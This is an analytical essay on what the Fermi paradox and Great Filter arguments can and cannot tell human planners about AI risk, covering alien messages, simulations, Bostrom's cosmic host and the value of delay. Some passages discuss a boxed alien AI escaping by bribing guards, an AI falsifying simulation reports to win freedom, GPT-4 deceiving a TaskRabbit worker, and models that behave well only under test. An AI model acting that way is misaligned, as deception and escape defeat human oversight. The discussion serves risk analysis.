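Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can certify a complex message as harmless. Simple messages, such as the pretend one in the 2017 test, are less of a problem. That message had 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757, so the bits form seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots. Once readers have worked this out, they can print the pictures and study them on paper, where a computer virus can't run. The message could then do harm only through its meaning, for example if it contained a threat that caused panic.

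Reading a longer message would probably require a computer. The senders might have compressed it to save transmission time, and unpacking it could take billions of steps. The instructions for unpacking it would be a program, so anyone who followed them on a computer would be running alien code.

Hippke and Learned's most extreme example is a message that offers a galactic library in the form of an AI, which will learn our language and answer questions. As a precaution, the recipients build an isolated computer on the Moon to run it, with bombs they can set off remotely. The AI might still get out, because the recipients have to talk to it to learn anything. It could offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or promise a guard that it will save his dying daughter. If news of the experiment leaked, some people might demand the AI's release.

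They conclude that if the AI has any chance of escaping in a given period, it will eventually escape. With a 1% chance each year, the probability of escape reaches 50% after 69 years and 99% after about 460. But this assumes that the experiment never ends and that security doesn't keep improving. If the readers destroy the computer after a year, the risk is only 1%. If they halve the annual chance every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Nobody would know the true chance beforehand, though.

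Such a library would be of little use to a species that wanted advice on controlling machine intelligence, because its readers could consult it safely only if they already knew how to control an AI more capable than themselves.

Turchin takes the danger more seriously. He describes a message with a beacon to attract attention, pictures that teach a language, a promise of advanced technology, plans for a simple computer and a program to run on it. The program is an AI that turns the receiving planet into another transmitter. He expects such messages to outnumber all others, as spam does in email, and considers listening for aliens riskier than sending them messages. He argues that we are most vulnerable now, while we have computers but no advanced AI of our own. His comparison with spam assumes that enough recipients run the program for it to spread. Radio searches have found no such messages,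 but they have covered too little of the possible range of signals for this to be strong evidence against them.

Hippke and Learned themselves think the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, so they "strongly encourage" people to read any message. They also recommend that humans send only plain text, pictures and music in simple formats, and never code. Considerate aliens might follow the same rule, and a history of their transition wouldn't need to contain a program.

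A message in plain text can still be false. A machine successor that had killed its makers might want others to believe that the transition had gone well. Suppose half of all senders are surviving makers, who all say they survived, and the other half are machine successors, 80% of which pretend to be surviving makers. A message that claims survival then has a 56% chance of being true, barely higher than the 50% we would have assumed before reading it.

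We could check some advice without trusting the sender. If a message warned that machines trained in a certain way learn to hide their aims, researchers could try that training on a small, weak machine. But a hostile sender might include good advice to win our trust, so confirming the warning would not show that we could trust the rest of the message.

### The post-detection principles

The International Academy of Astronautics, a society of space scientists and engineers, publishes principles for what researchers should do after a detection. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) traces them from the first version in 1989 through a shorter one in 2010 to a revision that began in 2022. More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the revision, according to a press release from the academy (2026).

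The International Academy of Astronautics' current *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 June. Under it, discoverers should first try to confirm the detection with the help of other observers. If they succeed, they should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their report should go through peer review and include any information they found in the signal. They should also keep the data in at least two places and make it available to other scientists. Nobody should reply until international consultations have considered whether to do so and what to say.

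The principles are voluntary. They mention "precautionary protocols" for protecting the evidence, but they include no rule for a message whose content might be dangerous. If a message contained a program, researchers who followed the principles would make it widely available. If a million people downloaded it and one in 10,000 ran it, 100 copies would be running.

Keeping a message secret might not work. Hippke and Learned point out that if the signal repeats, even amateurs may be able to receive it. Publishing the message also has an advantage, because thousands of independent readers are more likely than a small government team to notice a mistranslation or a lie.

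### Why a survivor might be wrong

Even honest senders might not know why they survived. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), quoted on the web page *Fermi paradox*, Sagan wrote that some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. A survivor may find it hard to tell luck from prudence, because it has lived through only one history. If its computers improved slowly because a vital mineral was rare, it might still credit its laws for its survival.

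Hearing from many survivors would not solve the problem. Imagine two galaxies, in each of which 1,000 civilisations have gone through the transition to machine intelligence and 100 have survived:

| | Survivors in galaxy A | Survivors in galaxy B |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilisations that limited AI** | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| **Civilisations that did not** | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |

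In both galaxies, 80% of survivors limited AI, and many of them would probably recommend that we do the same. The limits made no difference in galaxy A, but in galaxy B they made survival 16 times as likely. If all 100 survivors sent us their histories, we still couldn't tell which galaxy we were in. We would also need to know about the civilisations that died.

### The Encyclopaedia Galactica

A sender that had studied many civilisations, including failed ones, could make this comparison for us. Sagan's television series Cosmos considered a hypothetical store of information about the galaxy's worlds in its twelfth episode, *Encyclopaedia Galactica* (1980). In the next episode, Sagan imagines reading a galactic computer's entry on a dead civilisation that had advanced technology and a biology different from ours (transcript in organism.earth's *Who Speaks for Earth?*). The entry gives the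 civilisation's probability of surviving for a century as less than 1% and includes the words "Communications interrupted".

To estimate such odds from experience, the compilers would need records of many worlds that had been in a similar state. To tell the inhabitants what to change, they would also need to compare similar civilisations that had made different choices. Suppose limits on AI double the survival rate from 10% to 20%. By a standard statistical formula, the compilers would need about 200 civilisations with limits and 200 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Sagan's average spacing of 300 light-years, 400 civilisations would occupy a region more than 2,000 light-years across, so signals from the edges would take over 1,000 years to reach the centre. This delay might not be an obstacle for the compilers, since any sender we hear from is probably old.

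Even a large catalogue of civilisations could mislead. Those with a single government might find it easier to limit AI, and might also survive more often because no rival government rushed them. The limits would then look effective even if they did nothing. The compilers could correct for this by comparing civilisations with the same number of rival governments, but they would need many more cases. They might also have missed failures whose traces faded quickly.

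Running the same history twice with one decision changed would be more informative. Nobody can do that with real civilisations, but a powerful enough computer might do it with simulated ones.

### Histories without contact

In *Why Now?* (2012), the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn suggested why a superintelligence might run such simulations. Superintelligences may want to find one another, but light is very slow by their standards and can never reach some of the most distant ones. If the universe is computable, one superintelligence could instead simulate another and talk to the copy.

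A superintelligence wouldn't know which others to simulate, so it would have to search through many possibilities. In Tallinn's scheme, it simulates one history until a superintelligence appears, then goes back a step, changes something and continues. Next it goes back two steps, and so on. Histories that begin the same way share the early part of the computation. If each of ten steps can go two ways, the search includes two versions of the first step and 1,024 of the last.

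Tallinn used this idea to explain why we seem to be living just before a transition to machine intelligence, since a search of this kind would simulate that period far more often than earlier ones. He called everything in the talk "just a hypothesis". The purpose of the search he described was conversation rather than learning how to survive, but it would also produce histories that differ by only one decision.

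*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes simulations that bear more directly on survival. In a "Fermi simulation", an alien intelligence models many possible civilisations to find out why it sees no others, which would also help it estimate what destroys civilisations. In a "singularity simulation", an AI varies the conditions under which the first self-improving AI arises, partly to estimate what proportion of AIs elsewhere are hostile. Turchin (2018) suggested that a good model of a late filter might require simulating millions of civilisations.

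The forum post *Our Reality* argues that it would make sense for a simulator to start with biological species, because there are far fewer kinds of mind that could evolve than possible kinds of superintelligence. The simulator could explore the minds that could evolve and see what they build.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) also expects advanced civilisations to be able to simulate vast numbers of human-like histories. He raises the possibility that when civilisations fail to give their AIs the intended goals, nearly all of those AIs end up "misaligned" in the same direction. Simulated histories could test this. If species with very different bodies and societies kept producing AIs with the same unwanted goals, we would have good reason to expect the same problem here.

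### What simulated histories could show

Simulations would show what follows from the simulators' assumptions, not what happened on any real planet. If the AIs' makers survived in half of 10,000 runs, the standard error in the survival rate would be about half a percentage point. But if the simulators had misunderstood how AIs behave, all 10,000 runs could be wrong in the same way. To estimate the survival rate for the whole galaxy, they would also need to know how common each kind of planet and species is.

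The amount of computation is another problem. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating one human mind would take 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Ten billion minds would need 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup>, and even the lower figure is millions of times what the fastest scientific supercomputers can do today. Simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10<sup>80</sup>.

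Simulators would therefore take shortcuts. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, explains that a simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the people inside it. A superintelligence could add more when someone looked closely and correct any inconsistencies. But a simulation meant to forecast the fate of civilisations has to include whatever decides the outcome, which could be one engineer's mistake.

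Turchin and colleagues point out that quantum uncertainty and complexity prevent even the most detailed simulation from predicting the real world. A simulation might still give useful odds if it were run many times with small changes, which is how weather forecasters estimate the chance of rain.

The AI would be especially hard to simplify. To find out what a superintelligence does to its makers, the simulators would probably have to run a system about as capable. Bostrom suggests that they might shut down a simulated civilisation when it began to use too much computing power. If they did so just after its first superintelligence appeared, they would not learn whether the makers survived.

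Simulating millions of catastrophes is also morally objectionable if the simulated people are conscious, because it would cause enormous suffering. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI might switch off these people's experience during intense pain. Otherwise, it might refuse to run such histories.

### Needing the technology first

Humans can't use this method to prepare for their own transition to machine intelligence, because it requires a superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that anyone who ran such simulations would belong to a "technologically mature superintelligent civilization", and we would reach that stage only after the transition.

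Turchin and colleagues suggest that a self-improving AI could use simulated histories to test whether its next version was safe. This would help its makers if they were still in control, but they would have had to make the first superintelligence safe without such simulations. Before then, less capable AIs could help us build cruder models, for example of rival governments racing to develop AI. These might reveal weaknesses in an agreement between the rivals, but not what a superintelligence would do.

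*Hail Mary, value porosity, and utility diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposed another way to use superintelligences that we can't contact. Programmers would give an AI goals that made it want to act as hypothetical superintelligences elsewhere would wish. The AI would not need a message from them, but it would have to work out what they wanted. The programmers would still have to give the AI the right goal, which is a large part of the problem they were trying to solve.

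If we are in a simulation, someone may already be collecting the histories we want, but they would have a reason to keep the results from us. Bostrom notes that if they want to learn how civilisations outside simulations develop, a simulation becomes less useful once its inhabitants discover that they are simulated, because the inhabitants may then behave differently.

Even if we had an AI that could run these simulations, we would have to trust its report. An AI that wanted more freedom could claim that civilisations usually survived when they gave their machines more freedom. That claim might be no easier to check than a message from a distant civilisation.

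## What this reasoning can and cannot do for human planning

The lack of any sign of other civilisations is useful to planners only if it changes which action looks best. They would have to know what stopped other civilisations, whether the same thing threatens us, and what would prevent it. None of this can be learned from the lack of signs alone, so people who draw advice from it have mostly relied on what they already believed about AI.

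### Regulation, settlement and security policy

Garrett hypothesises that AI ends most civilisations within 100 to 200 years. He argues that this short lifetime makes strict global rules for AI and faster settlement of other planets urgent. But he got that lifetime by assuming that AI is usually deadly, so it adds nothing to the case for regulation, which can be made from what AI systems can do, without the Fermi paradox.

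He also calls effective regulation "very difficult, if not impossible", because countries have different priorities, some will be tempted to bend the rules, and AI research involves too many people in too many fields to police easily.

Settling other worlds may come too late to protect us from superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is 30 years away and a self-sufficient colony 100 years away. If we doubled the pace of settlement, the colony would be ready in 50 years, still 20 years too late. Garrett hopes that people on separate worlds could test AI in isolation and learn from one another's failures. But a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so a hostile superintelligence on Earth could attack a colony's computers the same day. A colony would give better protection against the other disaster he considers, a nuclear war on Earth.

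*Could AI be the Great Filter* (Bailey, 2023) is written for American intelligence agencies. Mark Bailey, who heads a department at National Intelligence University, looks for the filter by elimination. He cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and others that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Over 1,000 years that comes to at most 7%, far too little to stop nearly every civilisation. He considers climate change slow enough to respond to, and notes that humanity survived the nuclear threat of the Cold War. This leaves technologies that are harder to control, and he thinks AI is a good candidate.

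The elimination fails at an earlier point. Bailey rejects the idea that life rarely begins, because that would make the Earth exceptional and he thinks we should assume it is typical. But he overlooks a selection effect, since we would find life on our own planet however rare life was. He describes the same effect himself when he discusses asteroid impacts.

Bailey's version of the doomsday argument compares a total of 100 billion humans with a total of 10<sup>18</sup> and gives the larger total a probability of about 1 in 1,000. But his calculation uses 10<sup>14</sup>, and using 10<sup>18</sup> would give 1 in 10 million. Neither result holds under the Self-Indication Assumption, and neither is specific to AI.

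Bailey concedes that there is no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter. He still recommends considering a global moratorium on some forms of AI research, with the United States taking the lead. He also recommends that US agencies work with allies to analyse AI risk from the perspective of the Great Filter. A moratorium may be a good idea for other reasons. Governments that agreed to one would need to check for cheating, and intelligence agencies could help with that without relying on the Great Filter argument.

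Rutt, in *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*, argues that our uncertainty about the silence strengthens the duty to reduce existential risk. If the silence means others are hiding, he writes, "they are not breaking it on our behalf". His advice not to plan on being rescued is sensible, but it would be the same whether others are hiding, dead or non-existent, so the silence gives us no extra reason to follow it.

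At Davos, Hassabis said that what happens next is "for us to write". This fits his belief that the hardest step is behind us. An early filter would not make us safe, but it would leave much more room for our choices to matter than a late filter that stops nearly every civilisation.

### Precautions that may already have failed

If nearly every civilisation at our stage fails, most of them presumably tried not to. Carl Shulman's *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) explains what follows from this, starting with a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as Death had expected. Whatever plan the man makes, the fact that he makes it is a sign that it will fail, because Death has already allowed for it.

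Shulman argues that a late filter resembles Death in this story. If almost no civilisation gets through, almost none adopts a strategy that works, so our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it will fail. We could expect it to succeed only if we were very confident both that it was good and that hardly anyone else had tried anything as good, and knowing about the Great Filter would not make us unusual enough to justify that confidence.

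A simple calculation makes this precise. The share of civilisations that get through must be at least the share that adopt a strategy multiplied by its success rate. If only one in a million gets through, each strategy has a ceiling:

| Share of civilisations that adopt the strategy | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Half | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
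| 1 in a million or fewer | No limit |

The table gives only upper limits. A civilisation that banned the colour blue would be very unusual and no safer.

*“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, by Turchin and Yampolskiy, quotes a 2017 paper by James Miller and D. Felton that draws advice from this argument. Strategies that need few resources, have few side effects and look likely to work are the ones other civilisations have most probably tried, so we should lower our estimate of how well they work. Miller and Felton suggest paying special attention to knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. A billion years ago, for example, the universe might not have expanded enough for anyone to detect dark energy, the unknown cause of its accelerating expansion. Using such knowledge is a better way to differ from earlier civilisations than acting eccentrically,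 though nobody has explained how knowing about dark energy would help us survive.

They also make a more alarming suggestion, that the Fermi paradox should make us slightly more willing to try building a self-improving AI. A failed attempt might produce an expanding paper-clip machine, and we see none, which would suggest that few civilisations have tried this way out. But we would also see none if few civilisations had existed, or if failed attempts left machines that never spread. In either case, seeing none would not be a reason to take the risk.

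Turchin and Yampolskiy propose that a world government use a quantum random-number generator to make choices such as whether to give up nanotechnology or synthetic biology, and whether to develop quickly or slowly. If 100 civilisations had failed before us, the government would make about seven yes-or-no choices this way, because seven choices give 128 combinations. If only one combination is safe, the chance of picking it is 1 in 128. They prefer this to near-certain failure, but call it "a plan D" for use when other plans have failed or are already in place.

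They also warn that if every civilisation chose at random, most would pick bad policies, and the random choices could themselves be the filter. To avoid this, they suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomise at all. Vladimir Slepnev, commenting on a draft, compared the problem to an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner has in mind. If an equally clever student has already failed, it is better to avoid the obvious guess, "apple", than to answer at random. But civilisations don't know how many others have gone before them, so they can't tell how many of the obvious options to skip.

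The approach depends on being almost sure that the filter is late. Suppose ordinary precautions have an 80% chance of success if the filter is early and none if it is late, while an unusual plan has a 40% chance if it is early and 1% if it is late. The unusual plan is better only for someone more than 97.5% sure that the filter is late. Anyone less sure would be halving their chance of survival if the filter is early to gain a 1% chance if it is late.

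The silence can't supply that confidence. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* points out that an empty sky rules out the theory that there is no filter but doesn't change the odds between an early filter and a late one. Evidence from Earth could then shift those odds a long way. A late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, so each year without a nuclear war makes it less likely that nuclear war is such a filter. If the odds were a million to one in favour of one theory, about 20 independent observations, each twice as likely under the other theory, would be enough to make them even.

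The post also questions whether the precautions have failed elsewhere. Powerful people on Earth do not seem to take the Great Filter seriously. If leaders elsewhere did not either, policies that required them to may never have been tried.

This reasoning suggests looking for risks that we understand poorly. Suppose we put the risk of nuclear war at 10%. One new paper lowers the estimate to 5% but shows that earlier work missed important facts, while another uses excellent data to raise it to 20%. Neither figure is nearly high enough for a filter, but the first paper makes nuclear war a better candidate because it leaves more room for a large mistake in our estimate. By this reasoning, anyone worried about a late filter should focus on biotechnology rather than asteroids, whose risks we know fairly well.

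Turchin and Yampolskiy mention automatic transmitters that would start broadcasting to the galaxy only after a catastrophe on Earth. Even if this plan failed to help us, it would help other civilisations by letting them learn what had happened to us. The transmitters would have to survive the catastrophe and outlast the machines that caused it.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom draws a different kind of advice from the possible existence of others. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he asks whether their wishes should affect how we build superintelligence. He calls the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host". They might be old civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. His argument has five main premises:

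- A cosmic host probably exists, because we may live in a simulation, or in a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many advanced civilisations.
- The host may care about what happens in places it does not control.
- It can influence those places indirectly. If it predicts how we will act, and makes its own actions depend on that prediction, we have a reason to consider what it wants.
- Its members may share norms, either because advanced societies develop similar values or because they have found ways to cooperate.
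- We would have moral and practical reasons to respect those norms, much as a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment has reason to respect the other passengers' wish for an open window.

Bostrom concludes that if we build a superintelligence, we should try to make it a "good cosmic citizen" that is cooperative and modest and respects the host's norms. He also thinks the host may want us to build one, since it could understand and follow those norms better than we can.

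Bostrom therefore argues that a century's delay would hardly matter to a host on an astronomical timescale, but a delay that made us much less likely ever to build superintelligence would matter. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer a year ahead of its rivals stops to check its safety measures, and the pause ends naturally as the others catch up. In the other, world leaders impose a global moratorium. The moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because public opposition may harden and the agencies enforcing it may gain power. Bostrom doesn't claim that the host would always favour speed, because it may also want the AI to have well-chosen goals, and he says the paper does not weigh every relevant consideration.

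*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the argument depends on five successive assumptions. Advanced beings must be rational in a sense we would recognise, coordinate over vast distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must also be binding on us, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 17%.

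The post gives reasons to doubt several of these assumptions. Advanced civilisations might be indifferent to everyone else, or unable to predict minds very different from their own. If one civilisation could impose its will with almost no effort, its rules would be domination rather than norms, and we might have practical reasons to obey them but weaker moral ones. We may also be unable to establish by reasoning alone that a host exists. In the post's early tests of language models, different model families leaned towards different views and tended to stay centred on human interests. Present models are poor guides to a superintelligence, but these results don't support the idea that all AIs will discover the same cosmic norms.

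Even if a host had clear norms, they would help planners only if planners could guess them. If one possible host wanted us to hurry and an equally likely one wanted us to wait, planners would have no net reason to do either. The advice to build a modest, cooperative AI is less vulnerable to this uncertainty, mainly because many people would want such an AI anyway. Our failure to detect other civilisations doesn't affect any of this, because Bostrom's main reasons for believing in a host concern places we can't observe.

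### A decision about delay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay the development of superintelligence. A catastrophe would destroy something of value V and has a probability p. The delay costs c, measured in the same units as V, and would halve p. It therefore saves pV/2 on average and is worthwhile when

pV/2 > c

If p is 10%, the delay is worth up to 5% of V. Now suppose an argument about the silence moves the government's estimate to 8% or 12%. The delay is then worth up to 4% or 6% of V, and the decision changes only if the cost lies close to that range:

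| Cost of the delay, as a share of V | Best choice if p is 8% | Best choice if p is 10% | Best choice if p is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 4.5% | Go ahead | Delay | Delay |
| 5.5% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Delay |
| 20% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Near the threshold, the two choices are also close in value. If delaying loses 4.5% of V and the true risk is 8%, a government that delayed by mistake would be worse off by 0.5% of V on average. This is still a lot if V is the whole human future, but if delaying lost 20% of V, the same mistake would leave the government worse off by 32 times as much.

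An argument about the silence could move p much further than two percentage points. Someone might become convinced that a late filter stops 999 civilisations in 1,000. But if all of those civilisations had tried the same delay, 99.9% of them failed in spite of it. Since no more than 100% could have failed without it, the delay can have lowered the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with 5 in the original example. The more frightening belief therefore makes this delay at least 50 times less valuable. (Failing to pass the filter need not mean dying out, so even this person shouldn't simply set p at 99.9%.)

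The assumption that the delay halves the risk matters more than a small change in p. If p is 10%, a delay that removes a tenth of the risk is worth up to 1% of V, and one that removes nine tenths is worth up to 9%. How much risk the delay removes depends on what researchers would do with the extra time and whether rival developers would stop too, and we can investigate both on Earth. The expected loss from delaying also depends partly on human institutions. If the delay had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, and never building superintelligence would forfeit half of V, that chance would add 1% of V to the expected loss.

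### Evidence from our own transition

Most of the evidence for Garrett's and Bailey's advice comes from the machines in our own transition, which we can examine. For example, Bailey describes a safety test of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

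One lie in a test identifies a specific problem, a machine deceiving people while pursuing a task, though it isn't enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can repeat the test, change the training and see if the behaviour stops. Finding no sign of other civilisations doesn't give them a problem they can study this way. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter that both Garrett and Bailey cite, based its case for a pause on the behaviour of AI developers and the difficulty of controlling their systems, without appealing to the fate of other civilisations.

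A small experiment can also be far more informative than the silence. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a monitoring system catches 50% or 95% of a machine's attempts to deceive its users. They stage 20 attempts, and the monitor catches at least 18. The chance of this result is about 92% if the monitor's catch rate is 95%, and 0.02% if it is 50%. The engineers should move from 50% to more than 99.9% confidence that the rate is 95%. In the earlier example with rare and common civilisations, the silence only lowered the probability that expansion is likely from 50% to 34%, and this was not a probability of survival.

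Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that the risks from the Great Filter and from unfriendly AI are anti-correlated, so that at most one of them threatens us. Convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more hopeful than convincing evidence for only one.

Suppose exactly one of three equally likely possibilities is true: we face a late filter unrelated to AI, we face a hostile AI, or we face neither. Convincing evidence of a danger turns up 90% of the time if that danger is real, 20% of the time if neither is, and 1% of the time if only the other danger is real. If we find evidence for the filter but not for hostile AI, the chance that we face neither danger is 15%. If we find evidence for both, it rises to 69%, because at least some of the evidence must be misleading, and misleading evidence is most common when there is no danger. This result depends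 heavily on the 1% figure. If it were 20%, finding evidence for both dangers instead of just one would lower the chance that we face neither from 18% to 10%.

The main weakness of evidence from our own transition is that it comes from machines less capable than the ones we most need to understand. A monitor that catches 19 lies in 20 from today's systems might miss nearly all of a superintelligence's, and a machine that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Records of completed transitions elsewhere could help, because they would include what happened after the machines overtook their makers. We have found no such records, so planners have to extrapolate from the systems they can test.
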